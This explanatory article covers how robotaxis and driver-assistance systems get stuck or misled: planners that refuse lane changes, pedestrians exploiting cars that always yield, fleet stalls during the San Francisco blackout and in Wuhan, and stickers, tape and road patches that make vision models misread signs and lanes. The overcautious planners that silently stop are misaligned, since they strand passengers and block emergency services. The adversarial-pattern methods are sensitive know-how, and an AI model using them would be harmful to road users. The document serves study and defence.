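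One of the causes was again a small difference in distance. Apollo planned a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were no further apart than half the width of one lane plus half the width of the other, plus a buffer of 0.3 metres. For lanes 3.5 metres wide, the limit was 3.8 metres. In one test the measured distance was 3.88 metres, so the planner ruled out the lane change without reporting it, and the car never reached its destination.

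Kim and colleagues patched four of the causes, and those failures disappeared with no apparent side effects, so such faults can evidently be repaired one at a time. But each of their test scenes had only one other vehicle and no roadside boxes, so the tests don't show whether version 7.0 still had the weaknesses PlanFuzz had found.

Other researchers have found similar behaviour. In *BehAVExplor* (2023), Apollo could reach a deadlock with another vehicle when both moved into the same space. *SimADFuzz* (2024) tested InterFuser, a research system that drives with a learned model, and found 35 distinct violations. In 11 of them the car got stuck, for example because it would not change lanes to pass a stationary pedestrian. Overcaution is therefore not limited to Apollo or to hand-written rules. It is uncertain how much of this applies to commercial robotaxis, because outsiders cannot run the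 same search on Waymo's code.

### The advantage of stepping in front

A vehicle that always gives way also changes how people behave around it. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, used game theory in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) to argue that automated cars will avoid risk so reliably that pedestrians can cross in front of them with impunity, which would slow the cars in busy streets.

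For example, suppose a pedestrian loses 5 seconds by waiting for a car, and would give up a million seconds, about 12 days, to avoid being hit. If one human driver in 10,000 fails to stop, stepping out carries an expected loss of 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 seconds, so it is better to wait. If the car is certain to stop, stepping out carries no risk and saves 5 seconds. A pedestrian with no hostile intent can take advantage of this, and a hostile one can step out repeatedly or stay in front of the car.

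*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) compares human-driven and automated cars in a model of this kind. In the model, more pedestrians cross in front of automated cars because those cars tend to slow down when people are near. There is less evidence from real streets, and it concerns drivers more than pedestrians. Wan and colleagues cite reports that Waymo's cars had trouble pulling away from stop signs because human drivers took advantage of their caution, and that Volvo planned to leave its first self-driving cars unmarked so that other drivers would not bully them.

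Soni and Fox tested the idea with a real vehicle in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026). They used a model called Sequential Chicken, in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same point and each repeatedly chooses to go fast or slow. Both become more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to. The small chance that the vehicle will not stop gives the pedestrian a reason to let it pass sometimes.

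Twenty-seven people each crossed 20 times in front of a small automated vehicle, and the pedestrian went first in 57% of the encounters where the two would otherwise have met. The model matched the pattern of yielding well, but only if it treated being hit as equivalent to losing 3 seconds, and nobody would consider a real collision that minor. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding both a collision and the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close. The setting must also have mattered, since the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and a person on board could cut its power at any time.

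The operator had to make three emergency stops. Afterwards, all the pedestrians involved said that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. Three cases are very few, but they directly show the incentive to push harder when people know that something will stop the vehicle.

Sequential Chicken also offers a solution, which is for the car to sometimes refuse to yield. This is hard to accept on a public road because the car would have to carry some risk of hitting a person. Soni and Fox hope that briefly intruding into someone's personal space could replace the risk of a collision as the threat. This may suit a slow delivery vehicle, but a robotaxi that edges towards people to make them move would frighten those who weren't trying to obstruct it and could injure someone who stumbled.

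### Driving past cones that matter

California's ban on driverless Waymos on its freeways shows what can happen when a car isn't cautious enough around cones. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issued the order on 11 November 2026 and made it public six days later. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department as saying that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. The department cited the three cars that drove into closed lanes on Route 101 on 5 November, and another that tried to pass the Highway Patrol on Interstate 280 the next day. Officers there were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the vehicles behind them. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that one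 officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

The company had already tried to fix the problem. CBS News reports that it paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. Its cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. After the November order, Waymo suspended freeway service in other states too. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo said there was no collision on Route 101 and nobody was hurt.

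According to the June recall filing, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars could enter construction zones because they failed to recognise them or because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The article is a repost, so it is a weak source. If the quotation is accurate, the second cause was in the planner, which gave too little weight to a closed lane compared with some other danger.

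Instructing the planner to ignore suspicious cones would be risky, because a prankster's cone looks the same as a road worker's and the planner has to act before it knows who put the cone there. Suppose, for illustration, that driving into a real work zone is 100,000 times as bad as a needless wait. Driving on is then the better choice only if the chance that the cone is genuine is below one in 100,000. Even a single cone in an odd place could mark a hole or a spill.

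The wider scene can help a car tell whether a cone marks a planned closure, which usually has signs, lights and a row of cones. But the cars have missed these too. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS News that there were construction signs and flashing lights ahead when his Waymo sped up.

### Getting a stopped car moving again

Wan and colleagues suggest a safety margin that shrinks as the car slows down. A smaller margin can be enough at low speed because the same steering error moves the car less far sideways. If a car's heading is wrong by one degree for half a second, it drifts about 9 centimetres at 10 metres per second, but less than 2 centimetres at 2 metres per second. A planner could keep the 0.4-metre buffer at normal speed and accept 0.2 metres at walking pace, which would get the car through the 2.8-metre lane. An attacker could still slow the car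 down but could no longer keep it stopped with two boxes beside the road. Wan and colleagues note that the right margin also depends on the vehicle's size and the state of the road, and they did not build or test such a planner.

*Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) uses a different test for a blocked road: its planner calculates the left and right limits of the drivable corridor for each future moment, and treats the road as blocked only where they meet. The vehicle can then stop before it reaches that point. Such a planner could still be overcautious if its developers built large buffers into the limits.

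Creeping forward gives the sensors a new view and may reveal that a gap is wide enough, but the car may have lost track of what is beside or beneath it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the person, then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging the person underneath. A stopped car should therefore account for everyone who was recently close to it before it creeps forward, which makes creeping far more suitable for passing a box than for getting away from a crowd.

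Reversing could free a car that has driven up to an obstruction if the road behind is clear, but on a busy street other cars fill that space within seconds. Reversing also doesn't help a car that is surrounded by cones or has one on its bonnet. Apollo 7.0 has a routine for turning round at a dead end, but Kim and colleagues left it out of their tests because the simulator's maps lacked the necessary detail.

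A new route helps only if the car can leave the place where it is stuck. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, rerouting caused the permanent stop. Apollo makes a car wait at a stop sign by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and only the stop-sign routine can remove the wall. The car calculated a new route just after crossing the line, which erased its planning history. The software then treated the car as driving along an ordinary road and never ran the stop-sign routine, so the wall stayed. Wan and colleagues note that an attacker who prevents lane changes by following the car can keep doing so on each new route.

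A time limit can keep a car from waiting forever. According to Apollo's documentation, a car that is stationary for too long will reroute and leave the road, but Kim and colleagues found no such function in the code for a car stuck behind a stopped vehicle near a junction. The limit could instead trigger a request for human help. In *Autoware.Flex* (2024), a real car running Autoware stopped for a cone in its lane. A user who could see that the opposite lane was clear instructed the car to use it, and the car drove around the cone.

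A person can quickly judge things that the planner's rules cannot, such as whether a cone was put there as a joke. But the person's answer can be wrong, as with the Waymo whose two calls for help made matters worse, and answering takes up someone's time. Developers also have to choose how long the car should wait before asking. Asking after 10 seconds would clear the street sooner than asking after two minutes, but people would also get many requests about obstructions that were about to clear on their own.

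## How can many people or many requests stall a whole fleet?

A cone on a bonnet stops one car, but a single condition can stop many cars in a fleet at once, whether or not anyone intended it, because of what the cars share. They run the same software, so a scene that confuses one will probably confuse the next. One dispatch system sends them to their passengers. They use the same streets, where a stopped car blocks those behind it, and they all request help from the same remote staff when the software can't resolve a situation.

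This happened on a small scale in Atlanta in May 2026. Residents of a cul-de-sac, tired of Waymos circling through it, put up a traffic-calming figure. A dozen or more of the cars then backed up there, according to BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*, which relays reporting by CBS News.

### Fifty orders on a dead-end street

In July 2025 Riley Walz, a 23-year-old software engineer, set out to cause a traffic jam of Waymos in San Francisco as a prank. At dusk he and about 50 other people went to what he called the city's longest dead-end street and ordered Waymos at the same time. Nobody got in. The cars left after about 10 minutes, and Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee, according to Hoodline's *So-Called 'First Waymo DDoS' Attack Came from Same Tech Prankster* (2025). Walz made the prank public on 12 October and called it the first "WAYMO DDOS". DDoS stands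 for distributed denial of service, an attack in which many computers send a server so many requests that ordinary users can't get through.

Several outlets reported 50 orders as 50 cars. A caption in The Independent says Walz sent 50 Waymos to the street, and Hoodline opens with 50 cars but later writes of "dozens". Walz's own post and Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same*, mention only 50 people ordering. Fewer than 50 cars may well have come. According to Carscoops, Waymo explained that its system automatically detects and limits rides to one area, which would have kept later cars away. Neither Walz nor Waymo seems to have said how many cars arrived.

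The location is also uncertain. Hoodline put it at 1 Telegraph Hill Boulevard, near Coit Tower, but labeled its article AI-assisted. SFist guessed that the street was near the Presidio, a large park in the north-west of the city, but said this was unclear.

Waymo eventually switched off all rides within two blocks until the next morning. Walz thought the company had handled the prank well and compared the prank to the end of a big concert. The no-show fees totaled about $250, which would hardly deter anyone serious about disrupting the service. Still, the documented loss of service was limited to a few streets for one night.

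### The power cut of 20 December 2025

Five months later, a fire at a substation cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's (2026) filing to state regulators, the first signals failed around noon, and for about five hours the cars had no notable trouble. Waymo programs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes waits for a remote assistant to confirm that it may go. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume. Answers slowed down, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and sent the cars to park or return to their depots.

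Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days after the power cut, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the cut and attributes the backlog to "a concentrated spike" in requests. Waymo had introduced the confirmation check as a precaution during its early deployment. The check had worked in smaller power cuts, but the company had not yet adapted it to its larger fleet.

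Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that meet the state's definition of a stoppage, in which a car can't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. Many cars must have stopped more than once, and SFCTA is counting stops when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

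Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals. The total also doesn't reflect how long each stop lasted, which Waymo's representatives declined to disclose at a city hearing in March. The company had first refused to disclose even the number of stops, calling it a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

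According to SFCTA, Waymos held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called it 31 times and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, and asked her to get the cars off the road.

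Koopman told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said it did not look like a software failure in the cars, and that the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

The timeline supports Koopman on the suspension, which came nearly an hour after the surge began. Waymo's Sam Cooper told the hearing that the company did not immediately cancel trips or pause the service because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. That is a good reason to let current trips finish, particularly in a blackout, but Waymo could have done so while refusing new ones. Koopman's distinction between operations and software is less convincing, because the cars' rule of waiting for confirmation created the demand that the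 staff could not meet.

### How long would the cars wait?

Waymo doesn't disclose its request rate or how long an agent takes over each request, so these figures are only an illustration. Suppose 500 cars ask for help at once and there are 70 agents to answer them, the number Waymo had on duty worldwide in February 2026. If each request takes 30 seconds and the work is shared evenly, the last answer comes after about 3.6 minutes (500 × 30 ÷ 70 = 214 seconds). If each request takes two minutes, it comes after about 14 minutes.

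| Agents free to answer | Last answer at 30 seconds each | Last answer at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 7.1 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 70 | 3.6 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 140 | 1.8 minutes | 7.1 minutes |

The row for 35 agents may be more accurate for a single city, because the 70 agents serve every city where Waymo operates. The 70 also include Waymo's Event Response Team, which has other work dealing with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

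Real requests arrive over time, and a small increase can make a large difference. If each request takes two minutes, 70 agents can clear 35 a minute. Few cars wait long when 30 requests arrive each minute, but at 40 the backlog grows by five a minute and reaches 300 after an hour. A car that sends a request at that point waits almost nine minutes. A fleet can therefore cope with a blackout for hours and then jam quite suddenly.

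Waymo's published figures make the December backlog hard to explain. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced one request, all within the six hours before the suspension, the average would have been about 20 requests a minute, well below the 35 that 70 agents could clear at two minutes each. So either the requests were heavily bunched, the cars sent more than one per junction, each answer took much longer than two minutes, or far fewer than 70 agents were available. Outsiders can't tell which of these it was.

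Before Waymo published its account, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, offered other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He considered whether the cars had lost their wireless connection or had rejected everything the staff suggested. The first was worth considering because the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Smith also suspected that the queue was poorly managed. He argued that if a company sorts and assigns requests badly, delays can grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

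Requests for help can multiply because stalled cars block each other. Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others in the pictures from that night. Sam Gebler, president of the city's firefighters' union, has described the same effect, saying that when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". If five robotaxis are stopped in a single lane, answering requests from the four at the back achieves nothing until the first one moves, and those four may need help again when it does.

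Remote assistance saves money only because one person can serve many cars, and hiring enough people for the worst case would reduce that saving. In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) explains how a company might choose its staffing level using the Erlang C formula. Call centres use this formula to calculate a caller's chance of having to wait from the number of staff, the rate of calls and their average length. Goodall assumed that all driving in the United States was automated, that each car needed help once in 397 hours, and that each request took five minutes. About 19,000 people working in shifts could then support the whole country. But Boston alone would have about 147,000 cars on the road at a given moment, and the entire national staff could not serve them if they all requested help at once.

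The formula assumes that calls arrive independently, but during a blackout they don't. Daw and Hampshire (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, developed a method for calculating staffing when requests come in batches. A company can use it to work out how many more people it would need to reach a chosen level of reliability, but it still has to estimate how large the batches will be.

### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

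On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). According to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), the cars did not pull over, and some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. There were a few collisions but no reported injuries.

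The police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), but that term could mean almost anything. Tech Brew (2026) saw the stall as a sign of how much robotaxis depend on centralised cloud systems. If that is right, extra remote staff would have helped less in Wuhan than in San Francisco, because they can shorten a queue of requests but can do little for cars that have lost the system they depend on. The Chinese authorities later suspended new licences for driverless cars and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

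San Francisco had its next mass stall on 4 July 2026, when crowds came to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. Traffic, pedestrians and unexpected road closures left Waymos unable to move. Some were stuck for so long that their batteries ran flat and they had to be towed. Reports again differ on how many cars were affected. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* gives about a dozen, while The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) gives dozens. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* reports that more than 30 were stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours.

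It is unclear how much of the gridlock the robotaxis caused and how much they were simply caught in. In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, Lurie wrote that Waymos had stopped in travel lanes, blocked key streets and brought traffic "to a standstill", trapping shuttle buses. Uber also wrote to the city and blamed Waymo, but Uber's drivers compete with Waymo for passengers. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup matches.

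Lurie wanted robotaxi companies to prove that their cars can handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns before deploying them, according to KQED. He did not ask for a ban at big events. Barmann reports that he also asked companies to respond to breakdowns as they happen and to give local agencies more "operational transparency". The city cannot require any of this because the state regulates the cars. Later in July, KQED reports, he backed a bill in Congress that would require companies to give emergency services a response plan and a hotline staffed around the clock.

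On 14 August, six weeks after the fireworks, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan and its expansion into more of Northern and Southern California. Waymo had applied in January.

### Keeping a fleet moving

A dispatch system can refuse to send more cars to a street than the street can hold. This would limit a prank like Walz's without anyone having to work out why 50 people requested rides from the same dead end. Waymo said it was always refining how it distributes cars at specific locations, in a statement to Road & Track quoted by Hoodline. But a concert crowd places much the same orders as a group of pranksters, so a strict limit also leaves honest customers waiting. A higher no-show fee would fall mainly on people who don't turn up, but some of them will have missed their car by accident.

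Shutting down service locally prevents a jam from growing, but it also partly achieves the goal of anyone trying to deny service, so the shutdown should be as small and short as possible. The case for shutting down is stronger in a city-wide emergency, because acting late can leave hundreds of cars in the road. The cars also need somewhere to go. In December Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

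More staff would help, but only in proportion to their number. In the illustration above, doubling the agents from 70 to 140 still leaves the last car waiting about seven minutes if each request takes two. Answering all 500 cars within two minutes would take 500 agents. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), an Italian summary, reports that Waymo says it has improved its "surge staffing", the ability to call in extra people in a crisis, but gives no numbers. At the March hearing, the company would not say when it would have more capacity, but it discussed hiring workers from firms such as DoorDash to help stalled cars on the spot.

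Reducing the number of requests is more promising. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars why the signals are dark. Its product director Chinmay Jain told the hearing that in a region-wide power cut the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at such junctions, as Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. If this removed nine out of ten requests in the illustration, only 50 cars would request help, and each would get an agent immediately. Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so it can react sooner.

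Waymo introduced the confirmation check to catch mistakes at junctions, so these changes may let more of them through. The changes also address only power cuts. The gridlock on 4 July involved closed roads and crowds, and information about dark signals doesn't help a car find a way through them.

If robotaxis block one another, as Smith describes, the company needs to work out which car has to move first and deal with that one before the others. A simple queue doesn't do this, because it treats each car as a separate case. According to SFCTA, Waymo has created a kind of triage for operational problems, but it isn't clear whether this accounts for which cars are holding up others.

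California now lets local emergency officials close an area to self-driving cars by sending companies an electronic order called a geofencing directive. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the rules, which the state adopted on 28 April. A company has two minutes after receiving the order to direct its fleet to leave, and no more of its cars may enter. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. In December, one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The state can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate a closure, and it can limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it. According to Digital Policy Alert, the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, three days before the fireworks.

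Goodall warns that if officials can set up exclusion zones quickly and easily, they may do so more often, for longer and over wider areas than an emergency justifies. An order to leave also can't reach a car that has lost its connection, and a car that is boxed in or has a flat battery can't leave. Exclusion zones are therefore most useful early on, while the roads out are still clear.

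## Can altered signs and road markings make a car break the rules?

Cones, crowds and dark traffic lights mostly make a driverless car stop. An altered sign can instead make it keep going when it should stop, or drive at the wrong speed. Since 2017, researchers have printed patterns that make vision models misread signs, and some work almost every time in the laboratory. But when a team tried three published designs on four ordinary cars, the designs failed in nearly all the tests. A car detects a sign many times as it approaches, and one correct reading can be enough to defeat the attack.

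### Making a pattern work from many views

A pattern on a sign has to work as the car approaches, while the sign grows larger in the camera's picture, its angle changes, and sun or shadow alters its colours. A pattern tuned to one photograph often stops working after such small changes. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) notes that this led some researchers to conclude that physical attacks were not feasible.

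Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, overcame much of the difficulty with a method called expectation over transformation. It simulates many views of the altered object and looks for the alteration that does best on average. In symbols, it looks for the x′ that maximises

E[ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

where:

- x is the original surface, such as a plain stop sign, and x′ is the altered one;
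- t is one change of view, such as a particular distance, angle and brightness, so t(x′) is what the camera would see;
- E is the average over all such changes, with t drawn at random from a chosen range, T;
- y is the wrong answer the designer wants, and P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the model gives it in that view;
- d measures how different the altered and original surfaces look, and λ sets how much that difference counts against the pattern.

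Because of the logarithm, a pattern that works fairly well from everywhere scores higher than one that works perfectly from only one spot. With just three views and no penalty for visible changes, a pattern that makes the wrong answer 99% likely in the first view but only 2% likely in the other two has an average logarithm of about −2.6. A pattern that makes it 60% likely in all three views averages about −0.5, so it scores higher.

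Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 images and tested each under 1,000 random changes of size, rotation, brightness, noise and position. On average, the model gave the intended wrong answer 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surfaces. The model labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59 of 100.

A wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the surface. The designer also needs access to the model's inner workings. The simulated views only approximate real light, cameras and printing.

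### From stickers to tape

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used a similar method on road signs, combining simulated changes with photographs of real signs. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a model read it as a 45 mph speed limit in every laboratory picture. When they drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a smartphone camera on the car, the model made the same mistake in 84.8% of the sampled video frames.

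Eykholt and colleagues had built the model themselves and could inspect it fully. They also cropped each image by hand so that it showed little except the sign. When they cropped less exactly, the stickers produced the intended reading about 70% of the time.

A car has to find a sign in the street before it can read it. Eykholt and colleagues had attacked a classifier, which labels a picture of a single object. A detector searches the whole scene, draws a box around each object and labels what is inside. The box rarely fits exactly, so the size and position of the pattern on an altered sign vary within it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors on the Eykholt team's pictures and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as normal ones (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017).

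Lu and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence yet of a physical pattern that could fool a detector. About two months later, in December 2017, Lu and co-authors published patterns that did. Eykholt's group also adapted its stickers to target detectors.

In 2020 the security company McAfee showed that a much cruder alteration could affect a production car. Its researchers stuck a small strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and the camera in a 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85. With cruise control on, the car began to speed up. The camera's maker, Mobileye, objected that a person might also misread the altered sign. A newer Mobileye camera read it correctly in McAfee's tests, and Tesla had already stopped using Mobileye's cameras in new cars. The experiment is good evidence that a misread sign can change how a car drives, but weak evidence about cars sold today.

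### False lanes

Road markings are another target, because a driver-assistance system may steer by them continuously. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab put a few small stickers on the road surface at a test site. A Tesla on Autopilot detected them as a lane line and steered towards the oncoming lane. The researchers found it much harder to make the car miss a real line, and had to change the road conspicuously to do it. Tesla replied that a driver could take over at any time by steering or braking. This is a fair answer for driver assistance if the driver is watching, but it wouldn't apply to a robotaxi.

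Sato and colleagues (2021), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, designed a patch that looks like dirt on the road and shifts where the software detects the lane. They tested it on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people install in their own cars. In 80 scenarios made from real driving recordings, the patch pushed the car out of its lane more than 97.5% of the time, in less than a second on average, which is faster than most drivers react. In simulation, the car then crashed. In their trial with a real car, they replayed a recorded attack to the software instead of laying the patch on a road. The attack exposed a weakness in the version of OpenPilot they tested, but OpenPilot has changed since, and other systems may use different cues to find the lane.

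The best-known picture of a trapped self-driving car comes from James Bridle's artwork *Autonomous Trap 001* (2017). Bridle surrounded a car with a double circle of road markings made of salt. The outer line was dashed and the inner one solid, so a car that strictly obeyed the markings could enter but never leave. Bridle did not test how any commercial system would behave, and a modern planner with a map would have other evidence about where the road goes.

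### Thirty combinations on four cars

McAfee and Tencent each tested cars from one manufacturer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four 2023 or 2024 models, each from a different brand. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

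Wang and colleagues tried hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign keep the car from detecting it. They chose the three published designs that had already worked in physical tests on models other than those used to develop them: the detector version of Eykholt's stickers (2018) and designs by Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. On the original models, two of the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the published versions, and the rebuilt version of Zhao's performed better.

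They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each attack separately on two open detectors and relied on black-box transfer. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which gave them five functions to attack. With three attacks and two detectors, that made 30 combinations.

Wang and colleagues tested each combination three times on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, driving towards the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit as it passed the sign.

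| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's detector version | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao's | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia's | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

In the other 28 combinations, the car displayed the right sign every time. The two attacks that worked did so in all three runs, and both affected the stop-sign function of the same car. Neither worked on that car's speed-limit function. One of them was Eykholt's, which had the weakest record on unfamiliar models, so an attack that does poorly on average can still work on a particular car.

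Jia's design had the best record and had already fooled a real car. According to the University of Maryland's *Physical adversarial examples could deceive an autonomous vehicle's traffic sign recognition system*, Jia's team tested a new 2021 model in sun, in cloud and at night, from up to 30 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees to either side. The team did not identify the car, so outsiders can't tell whether it had older software than the cars Wang and colleagues tested or was a weaker model.

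An attack that works half the time could still fail three times in a row by chance, so the result for any single combination is uncertain. But 84 failures across 28 combinations are unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This seems high, because it counts every car from the five candidate brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of them.

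### Remembering a sign

Wang and colleagues suspect that the way the cars store signs in memory explains much of the low success rate. They parked each car, placed a sign in view for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign in every run. Ordinary tracking software typically stores an object for three seconds at most.

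Wang and colleagues use the term "spatial memorisation" for when a car remembers a sign it has detected, and the sign's position, until it has driven past. An attack that hides a sign from a car that does this has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once.

Suppose there are n such moments, each independent of the others, and an attack has the same chance of success, p, at each. Hiding then succeeds overall with probability pⁿ. A false sign appears with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that the attack fails every time. With 20 moments:

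- An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.
- An attack that makes a false sign appear only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

| Detection moments | Hiding, 90% at each | False sign, 10% at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

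Real frames are correlated because they show the same pattern, so successes and failures each tend to cluster. If all 20 moments always succeeded or failed together, hiding would work 90% of the time and a false sign would appear 10% of the time. The true figures should lie between these and the figures for independent frames. Correlation therefore makes it easier to hide a sign and harder to fake one.

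Wang and colleagues use two to five moments in their examples. The cars needed no more than a second to store a sign, and a driver at normal speed typically has a sign in view for at least two to five seconds. With five moments and a 50% chance at each, an attack hides a real sign at all five about 3% of the time and makes a false sign appear at least once about 97% of the time.

An attack's success also varies with distance, which an average conceals. Wang and colleagues printed the three attacks, photographed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and ran the pictures through the models the attacks had originally targeted. They then estimated how often each attack would hide a stop sign for the whole approach, at speeds of 25 to 35 mph:

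| Attack | Average success per frame | Success in the worst 5-metre stretch | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's detector version | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| Zhao's | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Jia's | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

Eykholt's stickers hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car that remembers signs would usually detect it. The estimate for Jia's attack is higher than its success rate over the distances where it worked least well, because the calculation allows for cars that take up to a second to store a sign, and a car travels more than 5 metres in that time.

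On six other models that the attacks were not designed to fool, the three attacks hid the sign in 39.1% of frames on average, but their estimated success rate over a car's whole approach to the sign was only 12.6%. Much of the gap between the published results and the car tests may therefore come from counting frames instead of approaches. At a rate of 12.6%, about four of 30 combinations would succeed. Wang and colleagues found two, and chance could easily explain the difference.

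But memory can't explain all the results. Two attacks fooled a car that remembered signs, while the only car without this memory was never fooled. The fooled car's stop-sign detector may have been weaker than the others, but Wang and colleagues could not inspect the software to check.

The slow test speed also favoured the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 at 30 mph. A car with memory therefore had about six times as long to detect the sign as it would have on an ordinary street. The attacks might succeed more often at normal speed.

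By this reasoning, false signs look more dangerous than hidden ones. Wang and colleagues estimate that Zhao's attacks on the six other models would succeed 12.4% of the time at hiding a stop sign and 64.2% of the time at making one appear. But they did not test false signs on the four cars, so the 64.2% is calculated from open models and may be far too high for commercial ones.

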